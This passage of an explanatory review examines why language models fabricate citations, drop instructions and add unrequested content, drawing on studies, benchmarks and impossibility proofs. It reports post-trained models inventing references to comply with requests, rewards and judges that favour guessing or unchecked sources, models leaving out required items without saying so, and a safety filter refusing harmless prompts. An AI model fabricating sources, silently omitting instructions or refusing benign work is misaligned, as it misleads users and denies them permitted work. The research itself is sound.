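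Each model received every question in four forms. The first was plain, and the second asked for at least two academic citations. The third added that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. The fourth asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, to check whether models fabricate more simply because they write more. Naboulsi then checked the resulting 40,840 citations against scholarly and legal databases, and had a language model with web access re-examine those the databases could not confirm.

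The clearest result came from changing only the prompt. The figures are the estimated chances that a response contained at least one fabricated citation:

| | Plain question | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Naboulsi predicted that asking for citations would raise fabrication more in post-trained models, and it did in all three fields. Asking for citations produced 28 percentage points more fabrication than asking for a long answer, so length was not the main reason. The difference was 13 points under the originally registered checking procedure, which Naboulsi later corrected after finding that it accepted too many citations as real.

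Base models often cited nothing when asked for citations, so their low figures don't show that they avoid fabrication. In one family, only 5 per cent of the base model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76 per cent for the final version. Naboulsi later added three more models. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, as post-trained models do. The rise in post-trained models stayed at about 40 points.

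A second prediction failed. Naboulsi reasoned that if models fabricate because guessing is rewarded, post-training should raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model probably can't recall it. The fabrication rate for obscure works rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent after the last stage, but it rose about as steeply for well-known works. The test on twelve models had only a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83 per cent, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

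Naboulsi also trained a simple automatic judge using only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format, with no information about whether the cited works existed. As predicted, it rated the post-trained model's response above the base model's in 86 per cent of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. A reward that counts sources without checking them would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. This doesn't show that any developer used such a reward.

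Naboulsi's answer to the title question is "possibly, but not proven". Obedience could explain the same results, because a post-trained model that can't recall two suitable papers can only comply with the request by making them up. Most of the rise had appeared by the end of instruction tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which nobody scores the models' attempts. That fits obedience at least as well as reward, although the models might have learned from the sample responses to answer when unsure.

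The absolute rates are rough estimates. In a hand-checked sample, the procedure caught 78 per cent of the fabrications, and its typical mistake was to mark a real work as fake. Only Naboulsi labelled the sample. The models had between 8 and 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026) included those systems in a smaller study, *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically against scholarly databases. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims about ideas. The sample is small, so the pattern is only suggestive,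 but it agrees with Naboulsi's main result. It also suggests that not asking for references may change what a model invents without stopping it from inventing.

### Whether invention is mathematically unavoidable

If models invent because guessing is rewarded, better incentives should help, but other researchers argue that no training method could remove the problem. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define a formal world in which every prompt has exactly one correct output, and count any other output as a hallucination. They assume only that a language model is a computable function, one that some program could compute.

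Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and all possible prompts as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Then define the correct output *f* for each prompt so that it differs from what the model with the same number produces:

$$
f(s_i) \neq h_i(s_i) \quad \text{for every } i
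$$

Model 0 is now wrong on prompt 0, model 1 on prompt 1, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. A stronger version makes the correct output for prompt *i* differ from the outputs of models 0 through *i*. Each model is then wrong on every prompt from its own number onwards, which is infinitely many. Adding training data or changing the design doesn't help, because the improved model is already on the list.

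Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical failure. Infinitely many prompts can together be very improbable. If the first prompt comes up half the time, the next a quarter, and so on, then all the prompts after the first twenty together come up about once in a million times. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can push the probability of error as close to zero as anyone likes, given some knowledge of how long the prompts will be. They conclude that when a real model fails, its data or its algorithm is at fault. However, their proof assumes nothing about the structure of language, so it could require far more data than anyone can collect.

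The formal world in Xu and colleagues' argument is also built to contradict the models. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects their argument for this reason, but reaches a similar conclusion from a different one. A model has to generalise from past examples to new situations, and in an open world nothing guarantees that a generalisation will hold.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can always abstain. They describe a program that answers questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Because this program never states a falsehood, they hold that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues concede that a model cannot hallucinate if it never answers. They add that their main theorem does not cover systems that use search engines or databases to get facts from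 outside the training examples.

Other proofs remove this option by counting a refusal as a failure. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the example of asking a model for a sentence that it cannot generate. Any sentence it produces is wrong, and producing none fails the task. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method does this correctly for every program. If a language model were wrong about only finitely many programs, correcting those answers with a lookup table would produce such a method. The model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many. But Mohsin and colleagues' theorem allows the model only two outputs, "stops" and "doesn't stop", and they say that refusing would reveal "incompleteness".

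The two sides largely prove different things. One shows that no model can answer everything correctly, and the other shows that a model can avoid stating falsehoods if it may leave questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that a system can trivially avoid false answers by abstaining on every input, and instead studies how large a class of questions a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly while never giving a false answer.

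When a model abstains instead of guessing, the publisher gets a draft with a missing fact instead of an invented one. If the model is unsure of Saturday's closing time and leaves it out, the notice contains no false statement, but visitors still don't know when the library closes. The impossibility theorems explain little about the library's late fee, since leaving it out required no difficult computation and the timetable determined what the notice could include.

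### Dropped instructions

Kalai and colleagues developed their theory to explain false statements, and it only partly explains dropped instructions. It best explains why models ignore instructions to withhold an answer. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the request to give a birthday only if it knew, and a test that scores only the date would reward it for doing so. The late fee may be a similar case. The library asked only for the timetable, but a person or program comparing two notices might prefer the more detailed one, just as Naboulsi's judge preferred responses with more citations. No experiment has tested that explanation for such additions.

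The missing telephone number is harder to explain this way. The bound allows for it, since *E* can be any set of faulty outputs, including notices without the number, but it predicts no particular rate of omission. The bound is useful for birthdays because nothing in the training text reveals an unseen date. The telephone number is in the prompt and its absence is easy to detect, so the misjudged share need not be high. The closest match in the theory is the letter-counting failure, where the prompt also contained the needed information. The theory attributes that failure to a poor model, which doesn't explain why a model would copy the opening hours correctly and omit the telephone number.

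Training models to score well on right-or-wrong benchmarks should also make them drop fewer instructions. IFEval, one of the nine such benchmarks, uses a program to check whether a response followed its instructions, so a model gains nothing there by leaving out a required item. Right-or-wrong grading could, however, help explain why models don't mention what they have left out. On a single pass-or-fail item, a notice without the required telephone number gets zero whether or not the model acknowledges the omission.

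Penalties for errors could even increase omissions. Kalai and colleagues complain that current grading gives no credit to a response that leaves out doubtful details. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of the Saturday closing time, and a marking scheme deducts three points for a wrong time and nothing for a missing one. The model scores best by leaving the time out of the notice. A scheme for grading how well models follow instructions would need a separate deduction for each missing item, large enough that the model scores better by including the item or saying that it could not.

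## The view that a text model can hold only so many instructions

Rewards for guessing don't explain why the library's notice lacked a telephone number that was in the prompt. Another explanation is that a model can keep track of only so many instructions while it writes, and drops some when there are too many. This would resemble the limit on human short-term memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at about seven items and Nelson Cowan later at about four. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, starts from those estimates and tries to measure a similar limit in a language model.

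Experiments support a looser version of this view. Models drop more instructions when they are given more, but they also drop some when given only a few, and most get worse gradually instead of failing at a particular number.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that a model follows each instruction with probability *p*, and that following one doesn't affect its chance of following another. The chance that it follows all *n* is then:

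$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

A model that follows each instruction 95 per cent of the time will follow all ten instructions in a prompt about 60 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent, it will follow all the instructions in a twenty-instruction prompt about 67 per cent of the time. To follow all eighty instructions in nine drafts out of ten, it would have to follow each one 99.87 per cent of the time.

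The library gave four instructions for its notice. If the model followed each one 95 per cent of the time, nearly one notice in five would break at least one of them. The small chance of failure on each instruction is enough to explain this, even if there is no limit on how many the model can hold. With a capacity limit, *p*, the chance of following each instruction, would fall as *n*, the number of instructions, grew.

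Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, measured both effects. They took 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well, and added between one and ten instructions to each. The instructions asked, for example, for exactly two bullet points, at least 400 words, or no use of the word "review". A program could check every instruction, and the team left out combinations that no response could satisfy. The two calculated columns in the table show a model's average rate raised to the tenth power.

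| Model | Follows one instruction given alone | Follows each of ten | All ten, calculated from the rate alone | All ten, calculated from the rate under load | All ten, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

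GPT-4o follows a single instruction 94 per cent of the time. If it followed each of ten instructions independently at that rate, 54 per cent of its responses would be flawless. The measured share is 21 per cent, because its success rate on each instruction is lower when there are nine others. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison more precisely, using a separate success rate for each kind of instruction. Across six models, their predictions for ten instructions were off by an average of 34 percentage points when based on rates for instructions given alone, but by only 2 when based on rates measured with the other instructions present.

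In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva ran a larger test, with 14 models and up to 12 constraints on each text, and also found that failures were nearly independent. The average correlation between failures on two constraints was 0.017, where 0 means no relation. Even so, models became unreliable beyond five or six constraints. As constraints were added, compliance with relational constraints fell 2.4 times as fast as compliance with constraints on individual words. How difficult a constraint was on its own didn't predict how fast compliance with it would fall. Vasileva takes this as a sign of a general capacity limit.

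The formula is inaccurate when several failures share a cause. If a response stops early, every instruction about its ending fails at once. When Vasileva had models pick out objects in pictures, the correlation between failures was 0.89, because a model that misperceived the scene got several things wrong together. The formula also predicts that the share of flawless texts will keep falling towards zero as instructions are added, but Vasileva found that performance levelled off at about 16 per cent. That level probably depends on the constraints, since a small Gemma model in Harada and colleagues' test produced no flawless responses when given eight or more instructions.

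### Longer lists of instructions

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used much longer lists. They asked 20 models for a business report containing certain exact words, such as "accountability", and raised the number of required words from 10 to 500. Even the best model included 68 per cent of the 500.

The models' accuracy fell in different ways as the number of required words grew. The reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, stayed nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then got worse and more erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily across the whole range. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, dropped steeply almost at once and levelled off at 7 to 15 per cent. Only the reasoning models' pattern looks like a fixed capacity being reached. When many words were required, most errors were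 omissions. With 500 words to include, Llama 4 Scout left out about 35 for every one it used in the wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

Part of the decline came from how short the reports were. When asked to include 500 listed words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word would have had to come from the list.

These results were soon out of date. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test and described the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no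 report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000 words, and refused some prompts because a safety filter apparently reacted to combinations of harmless words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000.

The limit changed tenfold in a year, so it is not a fixed property of language models. But a report that includes 99 per cent of 5,000 required words still omits about 50, and including a word is one of the simplest instructions. Arize treats the result as evidence about longer instructions, not as proof that models follow every kind of instruction.

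The results are much worse when only flawless answers count. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write a short essay following 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a fixed first word, a fixed closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and no exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. Each percentage in the table comes from 160 essays.

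| Flawless essays | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

No model wrote a flawless essay under 120 or 160 rules. If failures were independent, the figures for Claude Sonnet 5 would imply a per-rule success rate of 99.4 per cent with ten rules, 98.6 with twenty and 96.5 with forty. The rate falls even though the mix of rules gets easier, since the five structural rules make up half of a set of ten but only an eighth of a set of forty. This again looks like an effect of load. Memory isn't necessarily the cause, because working dozens of required words into a short essay while avoiding dozens of others is harder than working in five.

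GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and Eliav published the results for Claude Sonnet 5 in July. Labs have since released stronger models, which probably do better on both tests.

In writing tasks, one instruction can make another harder to follow. Kutomanov designed a task that avoids this problem by giving the model a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95 per cent of replacements correctly. When every word had to be replaced, it could handle 18 or 19.

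This "instruction capacity" is a point on a smooth curve, and a stricter threshold than 95 per cent would give a smaller number. If failures are independent, a text that used each of 37 rules once would be error-free only about 15 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so the number is weak evidence about current models.

Prompts in commercial use are often long enough for this to matter. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions written for real AI agents, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov's survey, even the best model followed fewer than 30 per cent of the instructions completely. By the formula, a model that met each of 12 constraints 90 per cent of the time would do roughly as well.

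Scores can look better than this when a language model marks the responses. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to prompts with ten instructions, and it passed 65.7 per cent as flawless, while the checking programs passed 21.3 per cent. With five instructions, the figures were 81.5 and 57.4 per cent, so the judge missed more failures when the list was longer. On AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written dialogues, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9 per cent of them, but a model judged those results too.

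### Competing work

Load can also come from the task itself. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 prompts from IFEval, each asking for a piece of writing with a formatting rule, and added an unrelated task at the end. The extra tasks were trivia, exam questions, arithmetic problems and news articles to summarise. Without them, three models followed the formatting rule 86 to 89 per cent of the time. With them, Mittal reports, compliance fell by 2 to 21 per cent. The largest drop was 19.5 percentage points, for o4-mini with five arithmetic problems.

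Compliance fell most for instructions about the end of the response. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with an instruction to finish on an exact phrase fell by 50 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and by 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely fell. Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies to every token the model generates, whereas a closing phrase matters only once, hundreds of tokens after the model starts writing. The instruction about the library's telephone number was of this more vulnerable kind.

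The design may exaggerate the effect. A model could end the essay with the required phrase and then solve the arithmetic problem underneath. The program would mark this as a failure because the phrase is no longer at the end of the response. Rules about the whole response, such as a fixed number of bullet points, have the same ambiguity. The study also used only six prompts for each kind of instruction, so the individual figures are rough.

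Extra rules and extra work each made the other's effect worse. With five formatting rules, o4-mini followed all of them in 55 per cent of responses when it had no arithmetic problems to solve and 32.5 per cent when it had three. Llama 3.3 fell from 95 to 75 per cent, while DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at 65 per cent. These results come from one run with ten prompts for each combination.

Long answers seem to have a similar effect. In LongGenBench, another test that Kutomanov describes, the prompt states what must appear at particular points in an answer of 16,000 tokens. Models began to depart noticeably from the instructions after about 4,000 tokens, and Qwen2-72B met only 24 per cent of the requirements for particular points.

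### Long conversations

As a conversation continues, instructions build up and the text between them and the next answer grows. Multi-IF, one of two tests of this that Kutomanov summarises, adds an instruction in the second turn and another in the third, while the earlier ones still apply. All 14 models got worse with each turn, and the score of OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 87.7 per cent to 70.7 per cent. The test can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of more instructions, because both grow together.

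SEQUOR comes closer to separating the effect of conversation length from that of the number of constraints. It uses constraints from real conversations that must hold for 50 turns. With a single constraint, accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent between the first turn and the last. With several constraints it fell by more than 38 per cent, and by more than 40 per cent when they were added one after another. Length therefore lowers accuracy by itself, but much less than it does in combination with several constraints. Replacing a constraint halfway through restored accuracy to its original level, but it then declined faster than before. A language model marked the answers, so the true levels may be lower.

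More recent models still have trouble. In *One Battle After Another* (2026), which tests models on conversations of increasing depth, GPT-5 has the highest stability score, 66.4 per cent, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, found much less deterioration. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, followed by up to 200 turns that each contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant or contradictory text. The models retained the 12 items far better than Ma and Liu had expected. However, in many turns the user asked for a summary of the session so far. Each summary would have repeated the key facts close to the next question, which may have helped the models retain them.

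### What may go wrong inside the model

Most of the evidence comes from counting failures in finished text, which doesn't show what caused them. Harada and colleagues cite 2025 studies that link instruction following to attention scores and the activity of particular neurons, but say they can't explain the decline they measured. The proposed mechanisms are therefore better understood as hypotheses, some with more support than others.

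**Attention spread over more text.** Attention weights add up to one, so every token in the prompt and the draft competes for a share. Suppose a token in an instruction gets *r* times the weight of an ordinary token, and there are *m* ordinary tokens. Its share is:

$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r+m}$$

With *r* = 100, the token gets 20 per cent of the weight among 400 others but only 2.4 per cent among 4,000. The model's own draft counts towards *m*, so an instruction loses weight as the answer gets longer. This dilution isn't automatic, because a trained model can compensate by giving important tokens higher scores, and it has many attention heads that can specialise.

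Gong and Zhang, whose work Kutomanov describes, looked for this effect inside small transformers. They trained the models on a memory game in which the player must decide whether each item matches the one *n* steps earlier. As *n* rose, attention became more dispersed, and Gong and Zhang linked this to the models' limit. The evidence is direct, but it comes from tiny models trained only on the game.

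**Position in the prompt.** Nelson Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer questions best when the relevant passage is at the beginning or end of a long input, and noticeably worse when it is in the middle. Lists of instructions follow a less regular pattern. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found about as many errors in the last third of the list as in the first third when lists were short. Late instructions had more errors in longer lists, with the widest gap at around 150 to 200 instructions. The gap narrowed again beyond 300, where models failed throughout the list. In an earlier test with 3 to 20 required words, GPT-4 favoured words early in the list while the smaller Llama 3 model favoured late ones, so a single built-in preference for one end can't explain both results.

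**Confusion between similar items.** Attention finds information by matching a query against keys, so two items with similar keys will both receive weight. For example, a model can confuse the Friday and Saturday closing times in a timetable. Wang and Sun tested this by giving models a stream of updates to named values and asking for the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two names, but right less than 5 per cent of the time with 46, although the input was the same length. Models with more parameters did better, while a longer context window made no significant difference. This is the best evidence that something other than input length limits the models.

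Models can also mix up their instructions. In one case from *The SIFo Benchmark* (2024), the first instruction was to remove the word "the" from a text. Llama 3 70B also deleted every "film", a word from the next instruction.

**Conflicts between instructions.** Two instructions can be compatible but hard to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words and never repeating a word. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call this a soft conflict in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They estimated it by giving a model two instructions at a time and counting how often it broke at least one. The average conflict score rose from 0.24 for prompts with two instructions to 2.03 for prompts with ten. They conclude that growing conflict is part of the reason models follow instructions less reliably as prompts include more of them.

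The scores don't establish that. Elder and colleagues add up the failures for all pairs and divide by the number of instructions, *n*, so the result grows with *n* even if no pair gets harder. Dividing their averages by *n* − 1 gives the failure rate for a typical pair, which is between 0.22 and 0.24 at every length. A pair also counts as conflicting when one of its instructions is difficult on its own. The figures fit *p*ⁿ just as well, though a longer list does contain more pairs that might clash.

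Harada and colleagues' programming test may offer a clearer case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code within 79 characters 97 per cent of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2 per cent of the time when it had five others to follow as well. One of those five required the text of the MIT licence, which in its standard form has a line of 78 characters. Putting a comment mark and a space before that line makes it too long. Harada and colleagues don't give this as the cause, but a conflict between rules would explain the sudden drop better than a shortage of memory.

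When two instructions contradict each other, the model has to drop one. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models favour certain types of constraint whatever priority the prompt gives those constraints.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that, as a general rule, banning something prompts a model to include it. Bans on words and commas were among the most reliable instructions in Mittal's experiment. The idea is still plausible, because to ban fees from the notice, the library has to put the word "fees" into the prompt, where attention can pick it up. Mittal's bans were mostly on arbitrary words, and a ban on something that library notices usually contain could be harder for the model to follow.

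There is better evidence that prohibitions harm responses. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word, and responses from seven models lost 14 to 48 per cent of their comprehensiveness. Obeying a ban can thus cause a model to leave out other material.

### Whether the instruction is lost in reading or in writing

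A model might fail to find an instruction in the prompt, or it might find the instruction but be less influenced by it as the answer gets longer. A clearer prompt helps with the first problem but may do little for the second.

The best evidence that models have trouble reading their instructions comes from MMMT-IF, also described by Kutomanov. In conversations of up to 20 turns about images, the user introduces as many as six rules about the form of the answers, which apply from then on. The share of rules that three models followed fell from 81 per cent in the first turn to 64 per cent in the twentieth. Repeating all the rules at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points on average. Repetition did not make the rules easier to carry out, so much of the difficulty must have been in finding them among the earlier turns.

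A limit on how many instructions a model can hold can't be the main problem in a short prompt. Mittal's prompts with one arithmetic problem averaged only 139 tokens, and models can find a single fact in far longer texts. When Eliav asked the five models about details in a fictional encyclopaedia, they answered at least 98 per cent of questions correctly with up to 64,000 tokens of text. Near the limits of their context windows, they increasingly refused to answer, but they never invented a fact.

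McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, provides more direct evidence that models lose instructions as they write. In 1,650 sessions, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read an instruction file with a rule to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines had no detectable effect on compliance, which stayed between 60 and 68 per cent. Moving the rule within the file or contradicting it in another file had no detectable effect either. But the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6 per cent with each additional function the agent wrote.

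McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. It also varied by task. The odds fell by about 17 per cent per function when the agent built a dashboard, but showed no steady decline when it built a login system. Still, a simple capacity account does not easily explain why the agent often dropped one trivial rule, or why twenty times as much surrounding text made no measurable difference.

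Mittal tested reminders with a revised prompt that put the formatting rule under a heading in capitals and ended by telling the model to remember it. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent, often higher than with no extra task. But the revised prompt also left out the original writing task, which cut the average response to a trivia question from 558 tokens to 248. Much of the gain could therefore have come from shorter answers and less work rather than from repetition.

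Mittal's test with several rules is a fairer comparison, because the reminder was the only difference between matched prompts. The reminder raised compliance by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Its effect in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, though much of that range may be chance because there were so few prompts.

Even if a reminder worked, it wouldn't show whether the model had lost the instruction while reading or while writing, because a reminder makes the instruction easier to find and also places it immediately before the answer, where it may keep more influence during writing. The results make most sense if both kinds of loss occur, with reading the larger problem in long conversations and writing the larger problem in short prompts with long answers.

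### Reminders, layout and second drafts

Repeating instructions just before the answer is therefore most likely to help in a long conversation. Reasoning models do something similar in their intermediate working. Before writing a blog post, DeepSeek-R1 went through all five of the user's instructions and planned how to meet them. In Harada and colleagues' test, it followed all ten instructions in 38 per cent of responses, compared with 19 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that step.

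Advice about where to put instructions is less dependable. Eliav placed the same 160 rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Compared with the system prompt, putting them in the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, lowered it by 8.7 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Bullet points and headings had no consistent advantage over plain text. Someone who sends many similar requests to one model can test the layout on it, but the result may not carry over to another model.

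*AGENTIF* recommends dividing a long task into parts with fewer instructions each, but a person or program then has to assemble the parts without losing anything.

In tests by Elder and colleagues, Llama 3.3 followed 66 per cent of individual instructions when a prompt contained ten. The figure rose to 70 per cent when they had the model rewrite its answer five times and choose the best version. It reached 75 per cent when exact checking programs chose instead, so the model had sometimes failed to choose its best version.

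All these remedies are meant for an overloaded model, but some omissions occur when the model has almost no instructions to follow. Ma and Liu asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word analysis of the economic effects of climate change and got 326 words. When they added an instruction to be as detailed and lengthy as possible, and raised the temperature, it wrote 988. A single request for 1,000 words can't have exceeded the model's capacity for instructions, and the second attempt showed that it could write at that length.

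## The view that habits learned in training override the prompt in text

A limit on how many instructions a model can follow might explain the missing telephone number, but not the late fee added to the library's notice. One explanation is that library notices on the web often mention late fees, so a model that has learned what such notices usually contain may add one even when the prompt rules it out. On this view, a model inserts material when associations from training influence the next word more than the prompt does.

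Researchers have proposed several ways that habits learned in training could override the prompt, and the evidence for some is much more recent than for others. Current models rarely substitute remembered facts for a document's contents when the prompt tells them to use only the document. But stray words in a prompt still affect what recent models write, and post-training can produce verbal habits that nobody intended.

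### Training examples that add to their sources

A model may add material because the answers in its training examples did. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, examined three collections of human conversations used to train chatbots. In one, Wizard of Wikipedia, a paid worker received a short passage and was supposed to draw on it when replying to someone else. Two linguists compared 200 replies with their passages and judged 42.3 per cent partly unsupported and 19.7 per cent wholly unsupported, 62 per cent in total. The other two collections had similar totals, 66.5 and 63.9 per cent.

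These figures include true statements that weren't in the passage, as well as opinions. In about half of the unsupported replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, workers shared their own thoughts, feelings or experiences. That is normal in conversation, but a model that imitates such replies learns to go beyond its source.

Dziri and colleagues then trained three models on each collection. After training on Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-2 produced unsupported material in 81.2 per cent of its replies, a higher rate than in the human replies it was trained on. The figure was only 36 per cent for CTRL, a model designed to favour statements that the passage supports. However, another 42 per cent of CTRL's replies were "uncooperative", which mostly meant that they copied chunks of the passage without responding to the conversation.

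The same examples produced very different hallucination rates, so the training data can't be the only cause. Dziri and colleagues also didn't train a model on a cleaned version of the data, which would have isolated the data's effect. All three models predate ChatGPT, and the results are weak evidence about current models, whose developers seldom publish their post-training data.

Similar problems can arise in summarization, where summaries written by people often include background facts that are missing from the article, according to *Mitigating Knowledge Conflicts in Language Model-Driven Question Answering* (2024). The paper also describes how a model can learn to ignore documents and answer from memory if the search system often fetches pages without the answer during training.

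### When a document contradicts memory

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested this reliance on memory in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by replacing the correct name in a passage with a wrong one and then asking models about it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept to their remembered answer about 47 per cent of the time. When Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages written to support the false answer, models accepted it about 96 per cent of the time.

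Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the passages, because swapping one name leaves other details that still point to the original. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata's experiment didn't vary passage quality.

That experiment gave five recent models 450 factual questions, each paired with a sentence that stated a false answer. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed. The sentence appeared either with the question or after the model had given its own answer. A further test used 100 of the questions and added an instruction to the prompt about which source to trust. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

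| Model | False sentence shown at once | Shown after the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | About 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | About 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | About 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | About 100% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | About 100% | 51% |

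The model relied more on memory when it had already answered the question and the fact was well known. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one in the prompt for 95 per cent of questions about obscure subjects and 71 per cent of those about popular ones.

The library told the model to use only the timetable. With that instruction, models in the experiment almost never chose a remembered answer over the document's, so a current model is unlikely to replace the timetable's closing time with a remembered one. But every document in the experiment directly answered the question. The timetable doesn't mention fees, so adding a late fee wouldn't contradict it, and the experiment didn't test how models fill such gaps.

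Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles and made versions with invented names, dates and numbers. Some of their questions couldn't be answered from the text, so the right response was to decline. If models fill gaps from memory, they should decline less often when the names are real. The results were suggestive, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

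On questions that the text did answer, all nine models did worse with invented names. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy across the whole test fell from 95.7 to 92.3 per cent. Yet only 1.0 to 3.2 per cent of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about invented versions matched the real-world answer. Familiar names evidently help models work with a text, but these models rarely replaced its contents with remembered facts.

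### A common association hides a rarer one

When asked for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the model Qwen-Chat named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The answer fits every part of the question except "African". *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for errors like this, in which one condition in a prompt outweighs another.

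In a follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on artificial statements so that they could control how common each one was. The statements came in pairs that shared most of their wording but had different endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". In different runs, one kind of statement was between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The team measured how often a model gave the common ending to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that ending correctly:

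$$
R=\frac{p(\text{common ending}\mid\text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common ending}\mid\text{common prompt})},
\qquad
R(P)=\alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c}
$$

Here *P* is how many times more common the first kind is, and *α* and *P*_c are constants fitted to the results. Each tenfold increase in *P* adds the same amount to the error rate *R*. The rate also rose with the logarithm of the model's size and with the share of the prompt that the two statements had in common. These errors did not require false statements in the training data.

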